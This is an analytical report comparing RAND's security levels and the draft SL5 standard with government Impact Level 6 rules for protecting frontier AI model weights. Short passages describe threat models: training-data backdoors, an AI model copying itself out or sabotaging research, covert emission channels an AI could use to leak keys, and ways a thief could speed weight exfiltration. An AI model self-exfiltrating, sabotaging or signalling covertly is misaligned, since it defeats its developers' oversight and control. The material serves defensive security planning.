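Training data is often less secret, because developers collect much of it from public websites or buy it from firms that also sell to others. This sourcing also lets outsiders influence what goes into the model. An attacker might publish material designed to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Keeping thieves out of the data center does not prevent this attack, because the developer brings in the malicious data while collecting training material.

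Outputs are difficult to protect because a commercial model must answer its customers. A competitor can collect large numbers of those answers and train another model on them, a method called distillation. The imitation may be worse than the original, but the competitor doesn't need access to the weights. RAND suggests, among other measures, limiting how much each account can query the model.

### RAND's Security Levels

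The terms SL1 to SL5 come from RAND's 2024 report, which defines each level by the strongest attacker the defense should be able to stop. None of the government baselines defines its levels this way. The report also gives a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that experts consider roughly the minimum.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
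| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access; an insider threat program; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption of weights in use; four independent layers |
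| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

The SL4 benchmark also includes compliance with FedRAMP High, so all 410 of FedRAMP High's controls count as one of about 40 items that RAND adds at that level. A company with FedRAMP High could still fall short of SL3, because SL3 includes approval by several people. The nearest equivalent in NIST's catalogue, AC-3(2), is missing from every government baseline described above.

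At SL5, RAND calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information and sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence with special handling rules. Impact Level 6 covers information only up to Secret, so a company that met all its requirements would still need more protection to reach SL5.

FedRAMP High and RAND's SL5 benchmark also lead to opposite approaches to lost encryption keys. Organizations often keep spare keys to meet FedRAMP High, but SL5 forbids any means of recovering keys, because a thief could use it too. A developer following both would have to weigh the risk of losing a model against the risk of its being stolen. The choice is easier for weights that have a safe backup under a different key.

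### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND based the levels on a list of 38 attack routes in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others are rare or expensive, such as eavesdropping on a machine's electromagnetic emissions, placing a spy among job applicants, or staging an armed break-in. But some attacks that sound expensive may be cheap. For example, one commercial USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device cost $180.

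Experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, assuming the target had only SL1's basic security. RAND generally assigned a route's countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight routes were probably infeasible for attackers below the SL4 class but feasible for states. A company that has planned only for criminals may have no defense against them.

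The 32 experts interviewed for the study largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about staff access to the weights. Some thought a company had to reduce it to the low tens of people, and others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

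The SL4 and SL5 benchmarks are therefore informed guesses. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme, and warns that it probably underestimates the threat because most state operations never become public.

Under RAND's definitions, an SL4 system can "likely" stop most standard state operations, but RAND gives no percentage for "likely". If a system has a 95% chance of stopping any one operation and ten independent operations target it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The wording for SL5 is weaker, since a system qualifies if someone could plausibly claim that it would stop most such operations.

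In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible with the technology then available and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. It considered models that interact with the internet especially hard to defend at that level.

Later work has mostly been about how to get companies to the higher levels. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for RAND by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares four options: mandatory standards set by Congress, a FedRAMP-style authorization for companies that sell AI to the government, certification by industry, and voluntary cooperation. It rates mandatory standards as the most likely to produce defenses against states, but also the most expensive for industry. A FedRAMP-style scheme would reach only companies that want federal business, and overly strict rules might drive some of them away. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*,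 by Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level into detailed requirements. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it describes itself as part of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. Lisa Thiergart and five co-authors wrote version 0.1 of the draft standard, which appeared in March 2026. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators took part in the technical work.

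In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank, among others, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. They say that the people thanked don't necessarily endorse everything in it, but they have had advice from people who know how AI companies work and how intelligence agencies attack.

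The assumed attacker is a state's top-priority operation, which few companies have ever had to plan for. It has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion, years to spend on the job, and access that its government has built up over decades. It may recruit insiders, tamper with equipment before delivery, break into buildings or feed the model malicious data.

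Thiergart and colleagues also consider an AI model inside the network that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research, which they treat as a kind of insider threat. Many of the defenses against spies should help, but the draft has no measures specifically for this case.

The design is mainly intended for a company close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This matters because an internal model can run on a network with no outside connections. A company that also wanted to sell the same model online would need another copy of the weights outside that network.

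The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028/2029, meaning that they could switch to it within six months of deciding to. Nobody has promised to operate at SL5 by then. The draft starts with the items that take longest because a company couldn't add them within those six months. The Task Force also thinks that, without a change of course, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

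Work on a practical version has begun. According to MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, Thiergart now heads an organization called Security Level 5, which is building mock data centers in coordination with leading AI companies.

### How the draft relates to Impact Level 6

The draft does not yet map its requirements to Impact Level 6 in detail. Thiergart and colleagues say that the complete SL5 overlay "will build on IL6" and that later versions will include this mapping. Until then, a company that met all the requirements of one would still not meet those of the other.

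A web edition that Thiergart and colleagues updated on June 4, 2026 includes 43 controls and enhancements from 10 of NIST's 20 control families. FedRAMP High alone has almost ten times as many. The web edition is version 0.1 and still describes the mapping as work for future revisions.

The closest thing to a mapping is the *SL5 Control Catalog*, a prototype web page with no date or named author. The stated plan is to start from Impact Level 6, change which controls are selected, and add new ones. Users can add assumptions, such as that the construction firm can't be trusted or that an AI model may act as an insider, but two of the four options are still labeled "Placeholder".

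The prototype also seems to get Impact Level 6 slightly wrong. It expands "IL" as "Information Level", and it gives FedRAMP+ precedence over the Classified Information Overlay where the two conflict, while DISA gives precedence to the overlay. The precedence error could affect staffing, for example, because one FedRAMP+ entry appears to allow permanent residents where Level 6 requires citizens. Treating the page as the promised mapping would be unwise.

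### What developers say about their own security

Outsiders' assessments of AI companies have been fairly discouraging. RAND found in 2024 that leading developers had not fully implemented even its most urgent recommendations, most of which it thought feasible within about a year. Belfield wrote in September 2024, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, that no company met SL3. Companies have had two years to improve, so neither judgment is good evidence of their current security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were a little more positive in 2026, suggesting that most leading developers might already take many of the measures in the lower levels for training methods.

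Developers can change their commitments, as Anthropic did in its policy on catastrophic risks. Earlier versions tied security requirements to a model's capabilities, using the company's own "AI Safety Levels" rather than RAND's scale. They committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not meet the next level's requirements in time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and no longer contains that commitment.

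The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organization, mentions RAND's levels in explaining the change. Anthropic argues that some protections make sense only if competitors adopt them too, since a company that stopped to build them alone could fall behind less careful rivals. It also cites RAND's view that full protection against states is not yet possible without government help.

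The competitive problem is real, but the appeal to RAND supports only part of the argument. In 2024, RAND called SL5 impossible, but not SL3 or SL4, so a company can't use that finding to explain a failure to stop criminals or ordinary state operations.

A recommendation to the industry also doesn't show how well Anthropic protects its weights today. The policy addresses that through Risk Reports, with rules for outside review and for redacting sensitive passages before publication. These reports are more useful than a bare claim to have reached a security level, because a reviewer can ask which attackers the company had in mind. But a company that describes itself as "SL3" or "SL4" is still assessing itself, on a scale that RAND did not intend for certification.

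### Cheaper attackers

AI models are also making some attacks cheaper. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break through a small, weakly defended test network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run without human help, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and about $50 of computing, but that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching and a setup error gave it a head start.

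This is a problem for a scale based on attackers' resources. RAND assumed that finding many unknown software flaws takes a large, skilled team, which is partly why it expects such attacks mainly from states. If a criminal group can get similar skill from a model, a company at SL3 may face attacks that its defenses were not designed to stop. Nevo expects AI to strengthen less well-funded attackers in this way. The $1 billion operation in the SL5 draft would also benefit, since it could spend less on finding software flaws and more on recruiting insiders or tampering with hardware.

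## Requirements that carry over: buildings, people, networks and encryption

Thiergart and colleagues ask for more than Impact Level 6 where a company can build or buy the protection, such as thicker walls or a second encryption device. They accept less where only a government can provide the protection, since an AI developer can't search intelligence files for a job applicant's name or get a government inspector to approve its server rooms.

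Their rules protect "covered models", which the developer itself decides are capable enough to need SL5, and related secrets such as encryption keys. A developer that sets this threshold too high could follow every rule and still leave a valuable model unprotected.

### Buildings

Impact Level 6 requires a facility that the government has approved for Secret information, but it need not be a SCIF. The SL5 draft takes its physical rules from the stricter SCIF standards, mainly Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) and its technical specifications. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued ICD 705 in 2010.

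Under the draft, any machine with network access to protected information must be inside a "Red Zone", a space that meets those construction standards. A "Black Zone" has no network path to protected information, though it may be in the same building. The rule covers offices as well as data centers, so a researcher in San Francisco who works on a model stored in another state would have to sit in a Red Zone, without a phone, webcam or wireless headset.

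The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous, soundproofed barrier. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must stay shut and block radio and optical signals. Openings for air, power and fire suppression must not weaken the barrier. People enter and leave through vestibules with two interlocking doors, where sensors check that nobody has followed an authorized person in.

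Alarm sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if protected material is locked in approved containers, and within five minutes if it is in the open. The draft repeats both limits without specifying which applies to servers. The five-minute limit seems to apply, because a running server can't be kept in a safe.

An intruder could pull a drive out of a rack in much less than five minutes, so the response time helps only if something slows the intruder down or sets off an alarm earlier, such as at the outer fence. The draft relies on layers of fences, doors and controlled areas around the Red Zone for this. A data center in a remote area would probably need its own guards, since the police could take longer than five minutes to arrive.

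Thiergart and colleagues call for an "applicable subset" of ICD 705, which depends on whether the company is worried only about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage, theft of research ideas and AI models acting on their own. They don't list the rules in each subset.

A company concerned only with protecting model weights could reasonably spend less on soundproofing than one that also wants to protect its methods. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), nobody can memorize model weights or pass them on in conversation. A hidden microphone is therefore little use for stealing weights, although it could pick up a password or a research idea.

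### Electronic emissions

Computers give off radio waves and cause small changes in the power supply, and both can reveal what the computers are processing. TEMPEST is the government's name for protection against this spying. At Impact Level 6, the TEMPEST control, PE-19(1), has to come from the Classified Information Overlay or from tailoring. The SL5 draft applies it to every Red Zone, where shielding keeps radio signals inside, dedicated equipment conditions the power, and all devices use wired connections.

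Servers that process covered models in a Weight Enclave also need shielded racks. These must meet an NSA specification for shielded enclosures, NSA 94-106, or an equivalent. The draft gives the requirement as 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. In decibels, attenuation is

A = 10 log₁₀(P₁ / P₂),

where P₁ is the power of a signal inside the rack and P₂ is the power that gets out. At 100 decibels, one ten-billionth of the power escapes, so a one-watt signal leaves the rack as a tenth of a nanowatt.

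The racks are a second barrier in case someone plants a receiver inside the building, where the shielding in the walls doesn't help. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced AI model could use emissions to communicate secretly. A program can turn the hardware into a weak radio transmitter by varying how hard a chip works in a deliberate pattern. Such a channel would probably be too slow to carry terabytes of weights, but it might be fast enough for an encryption key, which is short.

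Shielding a rack of AI chips would be difficult because the rack needs a lot of power and cooling, and every opening for a pipe or cable is a possible leak. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the racks need the full NSA specification. They also have not decided whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones might share.

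A builder would need more guidance than the draft provides. It cites TEMPEST/1-92 for the shielding of Red Zones, but that document's full title describes laboratory test requirements for emissions, not rules for constructing rooms. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of commercial standards, found that they rarely recommend sufficient protection against emissions outside classified settings.

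### Who approves the building

The government decides whether a building is fit for Impact Level 6. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager makes that decision.

This is the weakest part of the physical rules. The officer works for a company that may have spent billions of dollars on the site and wants to start training. The company also decides which parts of ICD 705 apply and judges whether it has met them. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of self-certification relative to government accreditation as an open question. Hiring an outside inspector with SCIF experience would be an obvious improvement, but the draft does not require it.

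Thiergart and colleagues think that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centers. MATS lists "AI705" research, presumably on such an update, among the SL5 Task Force's projects, along with physical tests of components at the Task Force's data center.

Changes to the requirements could be expensive for companies that build early. A company can add a guard or replace a lock in a few weeks, but it has to install continuous shielding while building the walls. A developer planning a data center now has to guess which requirements will still apply.

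### Staff

Impact Level 6 limits access to US citizens who have passed government background investigations. The SL5 draft replaces clearances with five private Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The company assigns every position a level based on that position's access to covered models and critical infrastructure, and reviews the assignments each year.

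| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, with closer monitoring | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the person and their references | Also give notice of travel and acknowledge the rules on dual authorization |
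| SenL-5 | Same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long questionnaire people complete for a government clearance. Everyone fills it in, even at SenL-1, and the company checks the answers against sources it can lawfully use. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1, with the interval shortening to 13 months at SenL-5. A move to a more sensitive job or a warning from the monitoring system also triggers a new check.

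An insider threat team brings together security, legal and human resources staff, and can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. It is uncertain how much the team can monitor. Thiergart and colleagues name privacy laws in California and Illinois as possible obstacles, and several leading AI companies are based in California.

The draft has stricter rules on physical access than Impact Level 6. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. At Impact Level 6, a cleaner may enter alone after a Tier 3 investigation. The draft also requires dual authorization for operations on model weights, a requirement Impact Level 6 lacks.

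Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 30 custodians and that each independently has a 1% chance of working for a foreign intelligence service. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The chance that at least two do is about 4%. The real benefit could be smaller, because a service that has recruited one custodian will look for a second, perhaps with the first one's help.

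The escort rule would be hard to apply in offices. Researchers at remote sites also work in Red Zones, and the draft requires an escort for people at SenL-4. A company could either put most of its researchers through SenL-5, which would greatly enlarge its most trusted group, or have its custodians spend much of their time escorting colleagues. Microsoft's "digital escorts" have shown that escorts offer little protection if they lack the skill to recognize a harmful command.

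### What private vetting cannot reach

Federal officials use the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) to decide who gets a clearance. The guidelines get their legal authority from the National Security Act, a 2004 law on intelligence reform and a series of executive orders. An employer has no comparable authority. It can interview references, look up public records and, with permission, run a credit check, but it cannot search intelligence files to see whether a foreign intelligence service has approached an applicant, or ask an allied government about the applicant's years abroad.

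This gap matters most for spies whom a state has prepared for the job. A disgruntled employee often gives some warning that a manager may notice, such as repeated conflicts with coworkers. A prepared spy may have clean records and excellent references, so rescreening against the same records every 13 months would probably find nothing new.

Government vetting also fails sometimes. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI both held clearances during the years they spied for Moscow. But a company has less information for vetting people than the government does, which is one reason Thiergart and colleagues emphasize dual authorization so strongly.

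They describe the Sensitivity Levels as the closest the private sector can come to clearances, and doubt that they are enough against a leading state. They suggest three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legal authority. A classified contract would cover only staff who need classified information for their work. Sharing information could cover more people, for example if officials warned a company about a particular applicant, but it would also give employees reason to worry about secret accusations they could not answer.

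In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the federal government must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility and not leave it to private business decisions.

The draft has no citizenship rule, and Thiergart and colleagues have yet to work out equivalent screening for non-US citizens and staff at international offices. Without a citizenship rule, the draft is weaker than Impact Level 6, because a US company will usually find it harder to check records abroad. It is also more practical for AI companies, which could keep foreign researchers whom Impact Level 6 would exclude.

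### Networks

An Impact Level 6 service is a closed Secret enclave, but its customers reach it through SIPRNet. The SL5 Network, where developers build, train and run their covered models, has no outside connections.

This network is "air-gapped", which here means that it is private but can still join data centers and offices in different cities over encrypted links. These links are the most exposed part of the perimeter because they may pass through places the company does not control. The rules for Weight Enclaves are tighter. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another.

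The draft also requires a protected distribution system for all traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves the Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. Such a system is a hardened conduit, often with alarms, that makes the cable inside difficult to reach. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the SCIF standards require one only for unencrypted traffic. The draft is also stricter than Impact Level 6, since encrypted traffic to a Level 6 service may travel over an ordinary telecom company's lines.

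Encrypted traffic still benefits from physical protection, because an attacker who can reach the cable can record everything on it and decrypt it later if someone finds a flaw in the encryption. Stolen weights could still be valuable a year later. A hardened conduit with an alarm makes the traffic harder to record.

It is unclear how the rule applies over long distances. The draft's overview mentions protected cabling for "nearby connections", while the control itself covers all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone. A model's answer sent from Texas to a researcher in San Francisco starts in a Weight Enclave and has to cross several states, and nobody is likely to build a hardened conduit that long. Perhaps the answer stops counting as enclave traffic once it enters the wider SL5 Network, but the draft does not specify this. Thiergart and colleagues also list a more basic doubt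 about whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a leading state.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a different design for sites that only run finished models. It divides the site into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, hardware that lets data through in only one direction. Stolen files cannot leave through a connection that only carries data in. RAND considers such centers possible today with proven technology and recommends them for national security and emergency response. A training site would be harder to run this way, because researchers constantly send code in and need results back.

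People still bring training data, software and replacement parts into air-gapped systems, and any of these could carry an attack.

### Encryption between sites

Traffic between SL5 sites passes through inline network encryptors, which sit at the edge of each site and encrypt everything sent to another site. The draft requires at least two in series, from different manufacturers. Each must contain a cryptographic module validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, NIST's 2019 standard for such modules.

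The standard has four levels. Level 1 covers basic requirements, such as correct use of approved algorithms, while Level 3 adds strong protection against physical tampering. FedRAMP requires validated modules, and the draft deliberately sets a higher level. In a rule aimed at controlled unclassified information, DISA sets Level 1 as the minimum for encrypting stored data. However, it requires Level 3 for the hardware modules that protect keys in a cloud key service.

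FIPS Level 3 is therefore a familiar requirement for sensitive equipment and is above the usual minimum, but it doesn't by itself make the draft's encryption stronger than that of Impact Level 6. Outside traffic to an Impact Level 6 service must use algorithms the NSA has chosen for national security systems, and the draft sets no such rule. A FIPS level measures how well a module implements and protects its cryptography, so it can't replace a decision about which algorithms to use.

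When two encryptors run in series, the first encrypts the traffic and the second encrypts the result, so an attacker who has found a hidden weakness in one must still break the other. Thiergart and colleagues take this "Rule of Two" from Commercial Solutions for Classified, an NSA program for protecting classified information with commercial products.

The protection depends on how different the two products are. Different manufacturers can use the same chip or software library, and a flaw in it would affect both products. If both products use the same algorithm, a mathematical attack on it would defeat both. The draft defines different suppliers only as different manufacturers, so a careful buyer would also need to check whether the products share components.

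Two devices also fail more often than one. If each works 99.9% of the time and their failures are independent, both work at once about 99.8% of the time. The devices should "fail closed", meaning that a fault stops the traffic rather than letting it through unencrypted. This protects secrecy but could interrupt work across the company, and the draft does not specify how to design the backups.

The government and its contractors can also use Type 1 encryptors, which the NSA certifies for classified information. Thiergart and colleagues consider these a higher standard than FIPS 140-3 Level 3 and suggest that they may be preferable if the government will cooperate. They also leave open whether Level 3 is enough against a leading state. An AI company can't resolve that uncertainty by buying Type 1 encryptors without government help, though a second encryptor reduces its dependence on any one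 product.

### Suppliers

At Impact Level 6, a provider needs a supply chain plan and must meet the supply chain controls that CNSS has added to its baselines. The SL5 draft relies on NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-161), which covers much of the same material.

A developer first lists its direct suppliers, what each one provides and how serious a compromise would be. The control for this, SR-13, comes from SP 800-161, not the main catalogue. The developer then assesses the suppliers continuously and uses its contracts to pass the security requirements down to the suppliers' subcontractors. The checks can extend to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers, such as the company that makes a part for a server component.

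The draft also calls for inspecting critical hardware before use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. To keep out counterfeits, the developer buys from lists of approved bidders and manufacturers. Outside engineers who work on critical components receive Sensitivity Levels, like the developer's own staff. If no supplier is safe enough, the developer can have a component custom built, and should then keep the source code and build instructions so that it can maintain the component itself.

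Many of these entries require little more than applying SP 800-161, and the company decides which components to inspect and how often. The draft also calls for several sources for important components, but only "where feasible". Where the market has too few suppliers, the company has to reduce the risk in other ways.

The Defense Department runs programs for trusted suppliers of microelectronics, including Trusted Foundry, but private companies can use them only when working on a government contract. Thiergart and colleagues think these programs could help with some components if the government agreed. Without that help, a developer has to judge for itself whether a foreign intelligence service has tampered with a chip, which is difficult even with good laboratory equipment.

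### When the layers conflict

A company that built SL5 on top of Impact Level 6 would have to combine FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253, the Classified Information Overlay, FedRAMP+ and the SL5 overlay. Where their requirements differ, meeting the strictest one usually satisfies the others. For example, if one layer allows an hour to disable a suspected insider's account and another allows 30 minutes, disabling it within 30 minutes satisfies both.

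Requirements that really conflict need an order of precedence. The unsigned *SL5 Control Catalog* ranks the four government layers in the order above, from weakest to strongest. DISA's rule reverses the last two.

DISA settles other conflicts piecemeal. It makes CNSSI 1253, along with the required baselines, the governing policy "in all cases", and it makes the FedRAMP+ parameter values mandatory. The order that best fits these statements, from weakest to strongest, is:

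1. FedRAMP High
2. CNSSI 1253
3. FedRAMP+
4. the Classified Information Overlay

The order of the middle two is the least certain, but it may rarely matter because many FedRAMP+ values came from CNSSI 1253.

Thiergart and colleagues intend their overlay to add to existing controls, not replace them. This works for encryption, since a Level 3 module also satisfies a rule that calls for any validated module. It doesn't work for staff, because a company can't satisfy a rule that requires a government investigation by assigning someone a Sensitivity Level. The complete SL5 standard will therefore have to specify which parts of Impact Level 6 it drops.

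Choosing the stricter rule won't always resolve a conflict either. FedRAMP High requires backup data lines to keep a service running, but each extra line out of an SL5 site is another connection to guard. A private developer's own managers would have to settle such conflicts.

### Impact Level 6 and the SL5 draft compared

| Topic | Impact Level 6 | SL5 draft | Draft compared with Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
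| Construction | Facility approved for Secret | A subset of the SCIF rules, with entry vestibules and a 5- or 15-minute alarm response | Stricter, depending on the subset |
| Approval of the site | Government | The company's own security officer | Weaker |
| Emissions | Left to the Classified Information Overlay or tailoring | Shielded Red Zones, and 100-decibel racks for servers that process covered models | Stricter |
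| Background checks | Government investigation, Tier 3 or Tier 5 | Private SF-86, repeated every 13 to 18 months | Weaker, because the company has fewer sources |
| Citizenship | US citizens only | No rule yet | Weaker |
| Entry to secure rooms | Tier 3 investigation or an escort | SenL-5 or an escort, with two authorized people always present | Stricter |
| Operations on weights | No dual authorization | Two people, including at least one at SenL-5 | Stricter |
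| Outside connections | SIPRNet and other approved circuits | None | Stricter |
| Cabling | Encrypted traffic may use telecom lines | Protected cabling for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone | Stricter, but unclear over long distances |
| Encryption between sites | Algorithms chosen by the NSA | Two FIPS 140-3 Level 3 encryptors from different makers | Stricter on layers, weaker on algorithms |
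| Suppliers | Supply chain plan and CNSS controls | SP 800-161 measures, without access to Trusted Foundry | Roughly equal, with more left to the company |

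## Requirements with no government equivalent: accelerators, weight theft and training data

The government baselines have detailed rules for physical security and background checks that an AI developer can copy or adapt, but none on how fast model weights may be transferred out of a building, what data on an AI chip should be inaccessible to its host server, or how to check training data for planted text.

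NIST's catalogue has controls broad enough to cover all of these, so Thiergart and colleagues add parameter values and guidance to existing controls instead of inventing new ones. For example, NIST wrote SI-3, Malicious Code Protection, with viruses and spyware in mind, and the draft applies it to poisoned training data.

Comparing control numbers would therefore make the draft look closer to Impact Level 6 than it is. Both include SC-7(10), on exfiltration, and SI-7(15), on checking software signatures. A company could meet the government's version of both controls and still have no limit on outgoing data and no check on much of the code its AI chips run.

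### Preventing exfiltration

SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent exfiltration and to test its defenses. ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* lists the frequency of those tests as the only parameter. A company can make dual authorization strong by setting that control's parameter well, but no choice of test frequency specifies how to prevent exfiltration.

In its discussion of the control, NIST suggests but does not require watching for the regular signals that malware sends to its operator, comparing traffic with its usual volume, searching for data hidden inside harmless-looking files, and disconnecting unused outside connections. All but the last depend on recognizing the theft. A thief who sends the weights out slowly, in the same format as normal traffic, has a fair chance of avoiding detection.

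FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253 both include SC-7(10), but neither specifies a method or a test frequency. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* adds no guidance or values to NIST's text, and CNSS adds only that insiders and advanced persistent threats are its reasons for the control. A provider could probably pass an assessment by scanning outgoing files with commercial software and testing once a year.

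One control in the catalogue, SC-31(2), Maximum Bandwidth, does limit transfer rates. It requires an organization to reduce the capacity of the covert channels it has identified. A covert channel is a hidden way to leak information, such as varying the timing of network traffic. Neither FedRAMP nor CNSS selects this control for any baseline. It also would not cover the simplest kind of theft, in which a thief sends the weights over an ordinary connection.

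### A hardware limit on outgoing data

To meet SC-7(10), the draft specifies hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave that limits how much data can leave per second. An intruder who takes over the software inside the enclave can't raise the limit, and the limit works even if nobody notices the theft.

The time needed to copy a model is

T = S / B,

where S is the size of the weights in bits and B is the outgoing rate in bits per second. Two terabytes of weights is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which gives these times:

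| Outgoing rate | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 32 megabits per second | 5.8 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | About 5 years |

A thief could copy the weights overnight at a gigabit per second, but at a megabit per second the transfer would have to run continuously for six months without anyone stopping it. By then, the company might have replaced the model with a better one.

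A capable thief would try to shorten these times, for example by storing each weight less precisely. Reducing each number from 16 bits to four cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts the 185 days to 46. If a company keeps the same model in several enclaves, an intruder in five of them could take a fifth of the file from each, which would reduce the 46 days to about nine.

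A company should therefore set one limit for all its enclaves combined. Thiergart and colleagues tell organizations to base the limit on the model's size and the threats they face, but do not mention combining enclaves. They propose no number and list the right thresholds as an open question.

The limit works only because the weights are large. At one megabit per second, a thief could copy out a 20-gigabyte model in under two days, so a small model that performs nearly as well as the large one needs a much lower limit. A short document explaining a training method would take about a second, and a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a thousandth of a second. If the thief had already stolen an encrypted backup of the weights, the key would be all they needed.

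The draft acknowledges part of this problem. It assumes that covered models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and requires other controls for models that aren't. It also calls for monitoring alongside the limit, including a running total of the data that has left. That total could expose a slow theft within the permitted rate, provided the company knows roughly how much data should leave through legitimate work.

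The limit would also slow a model that tried to copy itself out, although Thiergart and colleagues leave measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions.

### Serving a model through a narrow connection

A model's answers also have to leave the enclave. A service that sends out a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, at four bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second of bandwidth. A thief who could use all of that bandwidth could remove two terabytes of weights in under six days.

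In practice, users would notice if their answers stopped arriving, so a careful thief would take only part of the capacity. If f is the share the thief can use without detection, the time becomes

T = S / (f × B).

An attacker who uses 10% of a 32-megabit connection needs 58 days to steal the weights, and one who uses 1% needs 579 days. The company's safety then depends on how small a share of the connection its monitoring can detect, which is much harder to establish than the speed of a piece of hardware.

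Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data:

- remove the model's "thinking tokens", the working it writes before its final answer
- combine results inside the enclave and send out only the totals or the parts someone needs
- put systems that need a lot of data from the model inside the enclave with it
- have the covered model write a short plan for an experiment, and let a less capable model outside carry it out

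If nine out of ten tokens are thinking tokens, removing them cuts the service from 32 to 3.2 megabits per second, and a thief who used the entire connection would need 58 days. But researchers sometimes want to read the thinking tokens to find out why a model made a mistake. Moving more systems into the enclave also brings in more software that the company must approve and an attacker might exploit.

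These measures suit a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the main case the draft covers. A public service with millions of customers would have trouble staying under a low limit, and it couldn't run on the air-gapped SL5 Network anyway.

### Training at several sites

Companies may want to spread a training run over several data centers because one site may not have enough power or chips. Each site works on different data and calculates gradients, which indicate how to adjust the weights. The sites must then combine these gradients so that they all continue with the same model.

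A full set of gradients has roughly one number for each weight, so it can be about as large as the model. Sending two terabytes of gradients once a day takes a constant 185 megabits per second, and a connection with that capacity could also carry the weights out in a day. Compressing the gradients would help, but as long as the sites exchange nearly a model's worth of data, no speed limit can allow the exchange and still block theft of the weights.

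The draft resolves this by giving up the fast connection. Enclaves at different sites must not connect directly to each other, and any transfer over the limit must be made on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule, or need methods very different from those companies use now.

Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients daily on physical media. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Each site could spend the day generating and scoring attempts, then wait for the drives carrying the other sites' gradients. Methods that combine gradients every few seconds could not work this way.

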